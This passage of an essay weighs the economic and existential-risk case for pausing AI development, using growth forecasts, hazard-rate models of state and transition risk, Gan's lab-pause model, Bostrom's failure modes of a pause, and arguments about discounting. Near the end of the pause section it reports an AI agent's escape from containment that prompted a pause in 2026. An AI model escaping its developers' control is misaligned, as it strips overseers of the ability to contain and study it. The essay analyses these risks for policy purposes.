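In the 1-to-2 example it is 50%. On the γ = 2 curve it is 1/7, or about 14%, because the final years are hardly better than the present and an extra five years of ordinary life are worth 30 units. On the logarithmic curve it is 97%, because the final years are worth 206 units each, so losing even a few of them is a large loss.

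Ord objected to the usual case for progress, though he did not claim that progress is bad. He argued that the case relies on historical evidence that life has got better, and that no amount of such evidence can show whether progress has also shortened the future. Economic models leave out this possibility by assuming that growth goes on forever, so there is always a richer year to bring forward. Progress could also lengthen the future by protecting us from natural threats, but on Ord's estimates there is little natural risk to remove.

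Ord's argument applies to all progress moving together. Slowing AI while medicine, institutions and safety research carry on would be *differential progress*, in which some kinds of progress advance relative to others. Ord is open to arguments for this, but anyone making them has to show which kinds of progress are dangerous, and can't do so by appealing to the benefits of progress in general.

### How much AI might add to growth

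None of these calculations includes a special contribution from AI, and forecasts of that contribution vary widely. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects some of the high ones. Amodei has said that AI could push annual growth to 10–15%, and Leopold Aschenbrenner has written that it could reach 30% or more in the coming decade. Moll and Imas, both economists, think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline, though they say this is not a forecast, and have bet that growth in US income per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

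Moll and Imas recommend thinking about how well off people will be instead of how fast the economy will grow. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows at 4.7% a year, more than twice the American average since 1870. At 16.6%, it would grow tenfold in 15 years and a hundredfold in 30. They accept that AI's abilities are exploding, but doubt that everything else needed for double-digit growth will happen at once: fast automation across the whole economy, continued spending on the things that machines make, enough buyers and investment, no ruinous cyberattacks, and much faster technological progress because AI does the research.

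Charles Jones gives a related reason for caution in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Summer 2026). He compares production to a chain whose *weak links* are the tasks that people still do slowly. We each have about 100 million times more transistors on our desks than people had in the 1970s, but we are nowhere near 100 million times more productive.

A simple model shows how strong the effect can be. Output depends on tasks that are easy to automate and tasks that are hard to automate, and plenty of one can't fully make up for a shortage of the other. If AI makes the easy tasks free and unlimited, then in Jones's version total output rises by a factor of

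1 / (1 − s)

where s is the share of the economy's spending that went to the easy tasks beforehand. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so free and unlimited software would raise output by about 2%. If s is a half, output doubles, and if s is 90%, it rises tenfold. Most of the gain therefore arrives only when firms have automated nearly everything.

In a preliminary draft, *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti built a larger model on American data since 1950. They asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each period, a method they call heroic, and found that machines had improved at least three percentage points a year faster than workers at the same kinds of work. Growth came mainly from moving more tasks to machines. If that pattern continues, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry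 did, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. A critic on the blog Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects at least 30% growth by 2040 because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow.

Jones does think that AI may eventually speed up growth. In the journal article, which the Chinese site Huxiu translated as *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), he writes that growth could pass 5% a year if AI eventually automates almost all the weak links, over a period of decades. He has been on leave from Stanford since 30 June 2026 to work for Anthropic, which approached him when the article was already in proofs. Imas has joined Google, according to Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*. Both men now work for companies that sell AI, and any bias from that would probably push their forecasts up.

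AI's economic effects so far are small. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used a Federal Reserve model to estimate that building data centres has raised US output by about 0.3%. The stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6%. Most of the equipment is imported, and imports add nothing to US output. The gains come from extra spending, so they would largely reverse if the boom ended. They are weak evidence about long-run growth, which depends on productivity, and Furman calls the signs of a productivity gain "debatable and not large." Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists on the Fed's staff, reached a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, which they mostly completed in June. They attribute the recent rise in productivity growth mostly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

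Better AI won't necessarily settle the disagreement. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how quickly it will arrive.

### The cost of delaying AI

How these forecasts matter to later generations depends on whether AI permanently raises the growth rate or raises income once. Suppose that holding AI back delays its effects by five years while the rest of the economy keeps growing at 2%.

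If AI would have raised growth permanently to 4.5%, the delay leaves income 11% lower at every later date. The gap is 31% at 10% growth and 45% at 15%. These losses are much larger than those from a standstill in an ordinary economy, but their effect on welfare still depends on γ. At γ = 2, the delay lowers welfare by less than 5 units however fast AI would have made the economy grow, since a year at today's income is only one unit worse than a year of unlimited wealth.

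If AI raises income only once, delaying it causes no lasting loss. Suppose AI doubles income over 15 years, on top of ordinary growth, as it would if it made half of the economy's tasks free and left the other half unchanged. With a five-year delay, the doubling finishes in year 20 instead of year 15, and from then on people are as rich as they would have been without the delay. The total loss is about 2 units at γ = 2 and 3.5 at γ = 1, and it falls entirely on people alive during those twenty years.

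Jones points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring forward its dangers, because breaking one link can be enough to do great harm. An AI that is superhuman only at writing software would add little to total output, but a criminal could use it to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. If that is right, the first years of powerful AI bring much of the risk and little of the growth, so a delay in those years would give up less growth than the long-run forecasts suggest.

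A lasting ban would cause far larger losses. Electricity, antibiotics and computers never pushed American growth above 2% for long, and Jones suggests that growth would have slowed without them, since new ideas get harder to find. AI may be the next invention that keeps growth at 2%. If so, giving it up for good would slow growth permanently, and people who propose a pause should account for the chance that it becomes permanent. If a five-year pause has a 5% chance of permanently lowering growth by one percentage point, the loss from that chance alone is 2.5 units at γ = 2. At γ = 1, the loss is 25,000 units if income can grow without limit, more than twice the loss from a 1% chance of extinction. If income is limited, it is 500 units, a fifth of the loss from the same extinction risk.

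## Whether slowing down lowers the total risk

The comparisons so far have been between the income people lose by slowing down and the extinction risk they remove. They assume the fourth premise of the missed-danger claim, that a slower pace lowers the chance of catastrophe. But a slower pace also means more years with the dangers people already face. If those extra years add more risk than the caution removes, later generations are both less likely to exist and poorer if they do.

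### How yearly dangers add up

The *hazard rate*, written h, is the chance per year of an existential catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. At a hazard of 0.2%, humanity survives one year with probability 0.998, two years with probability 0.998 × 0.998, and so on. When the yearly risks are small, that product is almost the same as what we get by adding up the hazards and putting the sum in an exponent:

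S = exp(−X), where X = ∫ h dt

X is the *cumulative risk* and S is the *survival probability*. When X is small, it is close to the chance of catastrophe, so X = 0.05 means a 4.9% chance. X can exceed 1, and X = 1 means a 63% chance.

If the hazard stays constant, the cumulative hazard X grows forever and the probability of survival S shrinks towards zero. At 0.2% a year, humanity has an 82% chance of surviving a century, a 14% chance of surviving a thousand years, and about a two-in-a-billion chance of surviving ten thousand. A long future requires the hazard to fall towards zero fast enough for X to stay finite.

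The speed of progress affects two kinds of risk differently. *State risk* builds up for as long as a level of technology lasts. Nuclear stockpiles are an example, since each year that countries keep them is another year in which a nuclear war could start. *Transition risk* comes from the step to a new level of technology, such as switching on the first AI that can outwit its makers.

### Crossing a dangerous stretch faster

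If today's technology carries a state risk of 0.2% a year, and people can remove that risk after 50 more years of progress, the cumulative risk is about 50 × 0.002 = 0.1, or 10%. If they make the same progress in 25 years, they are exposed for half as long, and the cumulative risk falls to about 5%.

| Time taken to cross | Cumulative risk | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 0.05 | 4.9% |
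| 50 years | 0.10 | 9.5% |
| 100 years | 0.20 | 18.1% |
| Never | Grows without limit | 100% in the end |

Going faster through the first stretch lowers the total risk even if the next stretch is more dangerous. Suppose the next stretch carries a cumulative risk of 1. Crossing the first stretch in 25 years instead of 50 means the second starts 25 years earlier, which may look reckless to people at the time. But the total cumulative risk falls from 1.1 to 1.05, and the chance of surviving both stretches rises from 33% to 35%.

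Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, generalise this. They let the hazard depend only on the level of technology, A, and add up the risk level by level instead of year by year:

X = ∫ h(A) / (speed of progress at A) dA

Each level of technology contributes its hazard multiplied by the time people spend there, so faster progress makes every contribution smaller. If the sum of these contributions, X, is finite, any acceleration along the same path raises the chance of survival. If X is infinite, catastrophe is certain and a temporary acceleration doesn't change that, but a permanent one might, by making X finite. For example, suppose the hazard is 1/A, where A is the level of technology and A = 1 at t = 1. If A grows in proportion to time, X is infinite, but if A grows with the square of time, X is 1 and the chance of survival is 37%.

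If progress stopped permanently and left a constant yearly risk of catastrophe, however small, catastrophe would eventually occur. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that sends the world back to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and enough repeats of the past century would presumably end in disaster.

Even a short standstill can do a lot of harm. If the annual risk of extinction is 0.2%, a five-year standstill adds about 1 percentage point to the total risk. With a future of 10,000 years and γ = 2, that added risk lowers wellbeing by about 700 units per person, while the lost income lowers it by 5 units. Most of the harm that a standstill does to later generations could therefore come from the added extinction risk.

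A delay can lower cumulative risk if people later make up the lost progress. Suppose they hold back a technology that would raise the annual hazard from 0.2% to 0.3%, and after five years return at once to the path they would have followed. They spend those five years at the lower hazard, so cumulative risk falls by 0.005. This calculation leaves out any new danger created by catching up, which is an important consideration for AI.

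### Why richer societies might buy more safety

All this leaves open why the hazard should ever fall. That is the weak point of the time-of-perils hypothesis that Thorstad attacked, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner try to repair it with economics. In their second model, new technology always raises the hazard unless people give up some consumption for safety, through bans on risky methods or spending on things like the detection of new diseases. People consume a share x of what technology allows, and

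h = constant × A^α × x^β

where β is greater than both α and 1. With α = 1 and β = 2, a doubling of technology doubles the hazard if people consume everything they can. If they keep consuming what they did before, x falls to a half and the hazard halves.

How much income people give up for safety depends on how rich they are. At γ = 2, giving up 10% of income lowers the wellbeing of a person on today's average income by 0.11 units a year, but that of someone ten times as rich by only 0.011. The richer person also has slightly more to protect, since each year of life is worth 6.9 units instead of 6. At γ = 1, the same sacrifice lowers wellbeing by 0.105 units at every income, so safety spending rises with income only because life becomes more valuable.

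A planner in this model spends nothing on safety while people are poor, and the hazard rises with technology. Past a certain level of wealth, the planner spends more and more, and the hazard falls. Economists call this rise and fall a *Kuznets curve* and have found similar ones in models of pollution. The hazard falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. At γ = 1 the hazard eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t, which adds up to infinity over time, and below 1 it settles at a constant level.

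This makes it hard to defend fast progress on the grounds of both income and safety. At γ = 1, extra income keeps its value for very rich people, which is why a permanent slowdown looked so harmful, but catastrophe is then certain in this model. At γ = 2, humanity can survive, but extra income is worth little to people who are already rich, so the case for fast progress has to rest on safety.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the model with γ = 1.5, growth of 2% a year and a present hazard of 0.1% a year. In this simulation, the hazard peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Around nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes after the peak, because the hazard eventually falls by only about 0.4% a year. A sudden ten-year leap forward raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

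That gain is small. On the same numbers, a ten-year standstill would lower the chance of survival by about 0.65 points, but it would still make humanity safer if the extra time removed a one-off risk from AI of a little over 1%. Hubinger's estimate of the AI risk was above 10%, so the pause would have to remove only about a tenth of it. A pause in AI alone would add less exposure than a standstill in everything, since vaccines and other protective technology would keep improving.

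A permanent slowdown could do far more harm. If technology stopped growing exponentially and grew only as a power of time, t^k, survival in the simulated economy would require k above 5. With slower growth, people would not become rich enough in time to buy the safety they need.

### When speed makes things worse

The argument for speed applies to balanced progress, in which everything that affects the hazard advances together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of unbalanced progress. The hazard is A × x, where A is technology, which grows as (1 + t)^k, and x reflects laws and safety tools. These improve over time at a rate that doesn't depend on technology, so that x = (1 + t)^−2. Cumulative risk is then 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1, and infinite otherwise.

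| Growth of technology | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| None (k = 0) | 1 | 37% |
| k = 0.5 | 2 | 14% |
| k = 0.9 | 10 | 0.005% |
| k = 1.5 | Infinite | 0 |

In this example, speeding up only technology reduces the chance of survival to zero, and standing still is safest because safety improves anyway. AI could resemble either case. If safety research needs capable AI systems to study, it advances with the technology. But faster chips won't speed up safety if it depends on treaties, courts and public understanding.

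Transition risk weakens the argument further. Charles Jones has compared risky inventions to Russian roulette, in which the chance of death depends on how many times you pull the trigger, not how fast, so only stopping helps. If a new AI system carries a 5% risk whenever people build it, a delay leaves that risk at 5%. People still gain the years before the system is built, as in Ord's argument about the end date, but later generations are safer only if someone uses that time to reduce the risk.

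Faster progress can also make each step riskier. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume the yearly hazard is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta). Since a given advance takes less time at a higher speed, its total risk is proportional to speed^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk, perhaps because developers have less time to test each system before they build the next.

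Combining the two kinds of risk gives a safest speed. For example, suppose the stretch with a state risk of 0.1 at normal speed also has a transition risk of 0.4 with ζ = 2.

| Speed | State risk | Transition risk | Total | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of normal | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 61% |
| Half of normal | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 67% |
| Normal | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 61% |
| Twice normal | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 43% |

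Here the safest speed is half of normal, and slowing to a quarter of normal brings the total risk back up to its level at normal speed. If the transition risk at normal speed were only 0.025, the safest speed would be twice normal.

The December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth raises income and lowers risk. Above it, faster growth raises income but also raises risk, which is the trade-off that both claims assume. The safest rate is positive whenever there is any state risk, according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business leaders. The commentary then treats speed as the remedy for danger in general, but that doesn't follow, because a positive safest rate can still be lower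 than the rate at which companies are now developing AI.

Wise policy would widen the range of ζ in which faster progress lowers risk. In the 2024 model, once people have begun to pay for safety, a brief acceleration lowers transition risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), a threshold that equals 5 in the simulated economy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that this result relies on the generous assumption that one safety measure protects against every experiment under way. Monitoring sewage for new viruses fits this assumption, but protective equipment does not, because every laboratory needs its own.

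### Objections to the wealth argument

In the first version of the theory, a 2019 draft, Aschenbrenner made a stronger claim, writing that even short-term stagnation "could substantially curtail the future of humanity." The draft tied risk to how much people consume, a link Thorstad criticised. The 2024 version ties risk to technology instead.

Another objection applies to both versions. In an online discussion of the draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman pointed out that countries spend on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, a fear they can have however rich they are. The companies in the race models are in a similar position, and getting richer wouldn't change that. Shulman has since argued, in a paper with the philosopher Elliott Thornley, that governments do far less about existential risk than even an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would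 recommend.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their policy results assume a planner who spends the right amount on safety. They conclude that slowing down lowers the total risk only if policy fails badly, and for long enough to outweigh the benefits of getting richer sooner. An unregulated race to build AI is a plausible example. They also say that their work is not an argument against regulating risky technology, since growth lowers risk in the model mainly by making regulation strict sooner.

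A commenter in the same discussion asked why the draft's graphs covered hundreds of years when most debates about AI risk concern the next 20 to 100. The question still matters for the later versions. In the simulation, growth of 2% a year takes 35 years to double what people can afford, but some AI researchers expect the dangerous step within a few years. If they are right, rising wealth would have little time to change anyone's behaviour first.

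One comment on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggested that the argument for rushing towards a peak in the hazard probably breaks down if the peak is high enough. If people have to cross the peak, a higher one makes crossing quickly more important for the chance of surviving forever. But the comment is right about how long humanity can expect to last. If the hazard ahead never falls, survival forever is impossible, and people can only delay the catastrophe. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, a civilisation lasts a thousand years on average. If progress takes it to a permanent hazard of 0.5% a year, it lasts two hundred. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note the same effect for γ below 1.

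The effect of a pause also depends on how much of today's danger comes from current research and how much from things that already exist, because halting progress would remove only the part that comes from research. Ord's estimate of one in six covers the whole century, and most of it comes from technology that he expects later. The present hazard may therefore be much lower than his figure suggests, which would make a pause at today's level less dangerous.

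### A pause in a model of AI development

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies state and transition risk to AI itself. A laboratory divides its computing power between customers, research that makes its AI more capable, and safety research. Its computing power doubles every six months. Capability climbs from automated software engineering to AI that outdoes the best human experts, as in Gan's model of racing labs, and the hazard at any moment is

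h = (state hazard + step hazard × speed) × e^(−K)

The state hazard comes from keeping a model at its current strength, and the step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger one. K is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves every later hazard. At full speed, the climb again takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

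Gan then asks what a 12-month pause would do if safety research achieved nothing. Pausing at the start adds only 0.028 to cumulative risk during the pause, because the first model is not very dangerous. Meanwhile, the laboratory's computing power keeps growing, so the laboratory later moves faster through the more dangerous levels, which reduces cumulative risk by 0.201. On net, the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, from 75% to about 70%.

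Starting the same pause later holds a more dangerous model in place for a year, while the risk the pause avoids hardly changes. The two effects cancel out if the pause starts at month 12.8, and any later pause raises the total risk. A limit on research computing throughout the climb also raises the risk if safety research achieves nothing, because the laboratory spends longer at every level, including the most dangerous ones. In Gan's example, such a limit lengthens the climb by a year and raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

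The benefit of the early pause depends on the laboratory catching up quickly and safely. Gan assumes the step hazard rises in proportion to speed (ζ = 1). If it rises more than proportionally, the rush after the pause could add more risk than the pause avoids.

Productive safety research changes the result much more than timing does. If the laboratory afterwards repeats the path it would have followed, a short pause lowers risk when

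knowledge gained per month × hazard still ahead > hazard of the current model

At the start of the climb, with the usual safety effort, the left side is 0.086 × 1.386, or about 0.119, and the right side is 0.002. The gap narrows each month, because less danger lies ahead and the current model becomes more dangerous. From month 15.9, a pause does more harm than good. If the laboratory pauses for a year at the start and moves its computing power from capability research to safety, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15%.

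Delaying a pause can be better if stronger models make safety research more productive and early findings go out of date. If research becomes three times as productive as models get stronger, and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to start a year-long pause is month 9.2. Pausing then leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for pausing at the start.

The results depend on how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard, which nobody has measured. Gan fitted the value so that a year's pause would cut the risk to 40%, the AI Futures Project's guess for a regime of strict safety reviews. In the scenario, if research is less than 57% as productive as the fitted value, no rule lets a regulator guarantee both a cap on the monthly hazard and a delay of no more than a year. If research is at least 69% as productive, a laboratory can meet both limits by spending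 a year on safety alone and then resuming with a large safety budget, and the chance of catastrophe is then 8%. The model leaves out rivals and cheating, and assumes that the danger ends when the climb does.

### How a pause can backfire

Real pauses involve governments, rivals and voters as well as AI laboratories. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits of AI.

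Some of the risks of slowing down are those in the models above. A pause lengthens people's exposure to dangers that better AI might have helped control, including those from existing AI. If chips and algorithms keep improving while AI development stops, there may be an *overhang*, a store of unused computing power and methods that causes a sudden leap in AI capabilities when the pause ends. People would also have less experience of living with weaker systems. In an extreme case, the pause would last until anyone could run a dangerous model on a home computer, and no government could control it.

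A pause may also drive risky AI work underground or move it to less careful developers and less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security would push AI development into the military, where there would be more secrecy and perhaps less competent safety work. Countries that sign a treaty may cheat or accuse one another of cheating, and campaigning for a pause may intensify competition by drawing attention to AI's strategic importance.

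Several failures would make it harder to act when it matters. If people pause too early and see no benefit, they may refuse to pause again. If governments ignore warnings and nothing bad happens, the people who gave them lose credibility. Hasty rules may add paperwork without improving safety. AI companies may become defensive and sideline their own safety researchers, and extremists may polarise the debate until nobody can pass careful laws.

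The remaining failures would harm different generations. A recession caused by a pause, and the conflict that might follow, would mainly hurt people alive at the time. Later generations would suffer most of the harm if the system needed to enforce a pause grew into a permanent tyranny, or if a short moratorium turned into a ban that nobody lifted. Bostrom suggests that a moratorium could become permanent without anyone intending it, because if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have its own reasons to wait a few more decades.

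Bostrom gives no probabilities, so we can't conclude from his list of dangers that a pause would do more harm than good. He also mentions possible benefits, such as more money for safety research even if a campaign for a pause fails. But some of the dangers are hard to avoid together, because loose enforcement lets AI development continue in secret and tight enforcement makes tyranny and a permanent ban more likely.

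Bostrom therefore prefers a pause by a company that is ahead of its competitors and uses its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new enforcement agency and ends by itself when a rival catches up, but leads last only a few months. A government moratorium can last longer but introduces more of the failures, especially if it comes from a broad political movement against AI. A worldwide ban on all new frontier systems could avoid the military loophole, but it is the most likely to become permanent. Where American and Chinese projects are about equally advanced, Bostrom sees more promise in a limited agreement to suspend large training runs for a fixed time, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

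Together, his list and Gan's model suggest that a pause lowers the total risk only if developers spend the time on effective safety work and the AI they already have is safe enough to live with while they wait. Rivals must stop too, or be far enough behind. The pause also needs a date or a test that ends it, and some limit on how fast development resumes.

Bostrom and Gan differ most over when to pause. Bostrom expects the best results from a short pause near the end, when researchers can study the finished system before its makers release it widely. In Gan's scenario, a pause that late is usually harmful, because holding a very capable model is itself dangerous. Whether a late pause helps therefore depends largely on whether developers can keep the system contained while they study it. The agent's escape that led to OpenAI's pause in September 2026 is a reason to doubt that they always can.

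## Discounting, and what it does to each claim

The calculations so far have given a good year of life the same weight whenever it comes. Most economists and governments *discount* instead, counting a cost or benefit for less the later it arrives. At 3.5% a year, £100 of benefits a century from now counts for about £3 today. Discounting weakens both claims, because both concern people who live later, but not equally. One reason for discounting applies to money but not to lives. Even a discount that applies to everything reduces the loss from extinction more than the loss from a short delay.

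### The Ramsey formula

Economists usually set the rate with a formula that goes back to Frank Ramsey, a British philosopher and economist:

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the yearly discount rate for extra income, and g is the growth rate of income per person. As before, γ is curvature, the speed at which extra income loses value as people get richer. Pure time preference, ρ (rho), is the yearly rate at which wellbeing counts for less only because it comes later. Kelleher (2024), in *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change*, explains r as the return an investment has to beat. If r is 4%, giving up $100 now makes the world better only if people get more than $104 from it next year.

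The term γg discounts later dollars because later people will probably be richer. An extra dollar adds wellbeing in proportion to 1/c^γ, where c is the income of the person who gets it. If incomes grow by 2% a year and γ is 2, next year's dollar goes to someone 2% richer and adds 1/1.02², or about 96%, as much wellbeing as a dollar today. After a century of such growth, people are 7.2 times as rich, and an extra dollar adds only 1/52 as much. If γ is 1, it adds 1/7.2 as much.

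This reasoning doesn't apply to lives, because a year of life doesn't lose value when the person living it is richer. On the γ = 2 curve, it is worth 6 units today and almost 6.9 in a century. So γg reduces the loss that richer descendants suffer from slower growth, but not the loss from extinction. The British government's official guidance, HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), likewise sets a rate of 3.5% for ordinary costs and benefits but only 1.5% for effects on health and life, because extra years of life don't become less valuable as incomes rise.

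The earlier comparisons converted income into wellbeing before adding it up, so they already include the effect of γg. Discounting them at r would count that effect twice, so the right rate for them is ρ.

The formula works best for small changes to an economy whose growth we can take as given, but AI might change g. If it raised growth to 10% a year, incomes would double in a little over seven years, and at γ = 2 an extra dollar would then add a quarter as much wellbeing as before.

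The table shows how the losses from a standstill, a permanent slowdown and a small risk of extinction change with ρ. It again assumes growth of 2% a year and gives losses in units of wellbeing per member of the population.

| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 2: five-year standstill | 5 | 4.8 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| γ = 2: growth falls from 2% to 1% | 50 | 43 | 17 | 5.0 |
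| γ = 2: 1% chance of extinction now | 700 | 70 | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| γ = 1: five-year standstill | 1,000 | 100 | 9.8 | 3.1 |
| γ = 1: growth falls from 2% to 1% | 500,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 11 |
| γ = 1: 1% chance of extinction now | 10,600 | 260 | 8.0 | 2.2 |

At γ = 2, a pure time preference (ρ) of 1% removes about a third of the loss from a standstill and 99% of the loss from extinction. This is because most of the standstill's loss falls within a century, while extinction takes away all 10,000 years counted in the undiscounted column. Without discounting, the loss from the extinction risk is 140 times the loss from the standstill, but at ρ = 3% the two are almost equal. At γ = 1, the standstill becomes the larger loss once ρ passes about 0.5%.

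### A yearly risk of extinction works like a discount rate

If every year brings a 0.1% chance of extinction that nobody can prevent, a benefit due in 100 years has about a 90% chance of reaching anyone, and its expected value falls by 0.1% for each further year. Someone who cares equally about every generation would still discount at 0.1% because of this risk. In his 2006 review of climate change for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern rejected pure time preference and kept only 0.1% a year for the risk of extinction. His critic William Nordhaus used 1.5%. According to Mogensen (2019), in *The only ethical argument for positive δ*, their dispute over how fast to cut emissions came mainly from their views on discounting.

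*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares the risk of human extinction with the ordinary risk of dying. In its model, each person faces a chance m of dying every year, and humanity faces a chance M of extinction. A selfish person discounts for both, because either one ends that person's enjoyment. A family that cares about its descendants discounts only for M if the population stays constant, because births make up for ordinary deaths but extinction kills the descendants too. With m at 1.25% and M at 0.1%, the selfish person discounts at about 1.35% a year and the family at 0.1%.

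Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to believe extinction is more likely will become more impatient, and so less willing to pay for things that bring benefits later, including protection against extinction. This may help explain why societies spend so little on preventing pandemics and AI disasters. Growiec and Prettner make an exception for measures that people believe will lower M, such as a pause in dangerous AI development or certain kinds of safety research. People can approve such a measure and lower their estimate of the risk at the same time.

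That exception covers most of the choices in the AI dispute. Suppose that M is 1% a year for ever and that every year of life is equally good. A sea wall that protects people a century from now counts for 37% of its full value, against 90% if M were 0.1%, so the paradox holds for investments that do not change M. But the whole future is worth 1/M, or 100 years of present life, and a measure that permanently cut M to 0.9% would raise this to 111 years. That 11-year gain far exceeds the loss from a five-year standstill at γ = 2, which is less than one year. A weaker version of the paradox survives, since the same one-tenth cut would be worth 111 years if M started at 0.1%. Thorstad's model has the same feature, because a high risk leaves a shorter future to save.

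The discount rate should include only risk that nobody can change. A planner who also included the avoidable risk from AI would treat the chance of extinction as a reason to care less about preventing it.

### The case against pure time preference

Parfit (1981), in *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate*, argued that timing has no moral importance of its own, and he made the case at greater length two years later in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*. At a discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year counts for as much as about 285 million deaths 400 years from now. (Parfit wrote more than a billion, which would take about 425 years, but the error doesn't affect his argument.) He examined six reasons for discounting, and usually replied that the reason concerns something that often goes along with distance in time, so we should count that thing directly.

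We should give less weight to effects that may never happen, and many predictions about the distant future are wrong. But most predictions don't become less reliable by a fixed percentage every year, and some become more reliable. A constant risk of extinction is a rare case in which the chance of a benefit falls at a steady rate. If that risk ends after a few decades, as the time-of-perils hypothesis holds, the discount for it should end too.

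Another argument for discounting is that money available now can earn a return. Parfit imagined a policy that will cause a genetic deformity in twenty years. We could set aside a small sum today that would grow into full compensation, whereas a deformity next year would require almost the full sum now. He replied that this makes later compensation cheaper without making the deformity any less bad, and that it is irrelevant if nobody is going to pay. In the AI dispute, the point about compensation helps only the case for slowing AI down. People who slow it down could in principle save more and leave their descendants a fund to make up for lost income, but no fund can compensate for extinction, because nobody would remain to receive the money.

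Parfit accepted that an extra dollar does less for richer successors, which is the idea behind γg. But this reason for discounting depends on their wealth, not on when they are born, and some of our successors may not be richer than we are.

Economists also worry that, without a discount, a small benefit that lasts forever could justify any sacrifice today. Mogensen recounts that the economist Kenneth Arrow calculated how much people should save if ρ were zero and found that it was at least two-thirds of their income, which he thought an unacceptable burden. Parfit replied that we should address this worry by limiting what any generation has to give up. A discount rate could lead us to prevent a minor catastrophe soon rather than a major one later, even when both would require the same sacrifice.

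The example is convincing, though someone still has to say where the limit lies. Any limit would restrain both claims, because it would protect people now alive from endless saving for growth and from waiting millions of years for safety. A pause of a few years would be a much smaller sacrifice, except for people who would die of a disease that AI might have helped to cure.

Some writers argue that in a democracy, if most voters care less about the distant future, their government should too. Parfit answered that this concerns who should decide, and that a majority can be wrong about what matters. The last of the six reasons is that we owe more to people close to us. Parfit accepted part of this reason, but thought that our concern should stop falling after a few generations, and should not fall at all when we would be inflicting grave harm. He repeated this passage in *Reasons and Persons*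 (1984) and in a 1992 paper with Tyler Cowen.

Cowen later distinguished discounting within a life from discounting across generations, in Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible* (2019). Satisfying a person's wish to have a pleasure sooner may be good for that person, even if the wish is irrational. Across generations, the people who wait and the people who gain are different, so there is no single person whose wish we could satisfy. A patient's wish for an early cure therefore counts in a way that a society's impatience about its descendants does not.

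Parfit's replies remove reasons that people have confused with time preference, but they don't prove that time itself has no weight. He argued that it has none by comparing time with space, since nobody thinks that we may care less about the effects of our acts at some rate per yard. Defenders of time preference reject the comparison or look for a relationship that does weaken with time.

### Defences of caring more about nearer generations

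Mogensen takes the second course and defends *discounting for kinship*. We may care more about our children than about strangers without thinking that strangers have a lower moral status. The next generation consists of our children, nephews and nieces, and each later generation is less closely related to us. So we may give each generation somewhat less weight than the one before.

He disputes Parfit's claim that special relationships make no difference to grave harms. In one thought experiment, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Many people who think the bystander may divert it would change their minds if the one person were the bystander's own child.

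A harder problem is that most future people will not be the descendants of any given person. Mogensen answers with an example about two parents, each with a child drowning beside a third child. Neither parent can rescue anyone alone, but together they can save two of the three. It seems they should save their own two children, although neither has a special reason to care about the other's child. In the same way, he argues, everyone alive today may jointly favour the next generation over later ones when the whole world has to act together, as in regulating AI risks.

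Kinship can justify only a limited discount. The extra concern we have for our own family fades over the generations, leaving the concern we owe to anyone, so a distant descendant should never count for less than a stranger alive today. Nordhaus's 1.5% rate breaks this rule. Over 500 years it makes one of us worth 1,710 of our descendants, and Mogensen thinks nobody should value themselves at 1,710 living strangers. He suggests that the weight of a future person should never drop below 1/500, apart from any discount for the risk of extinction.

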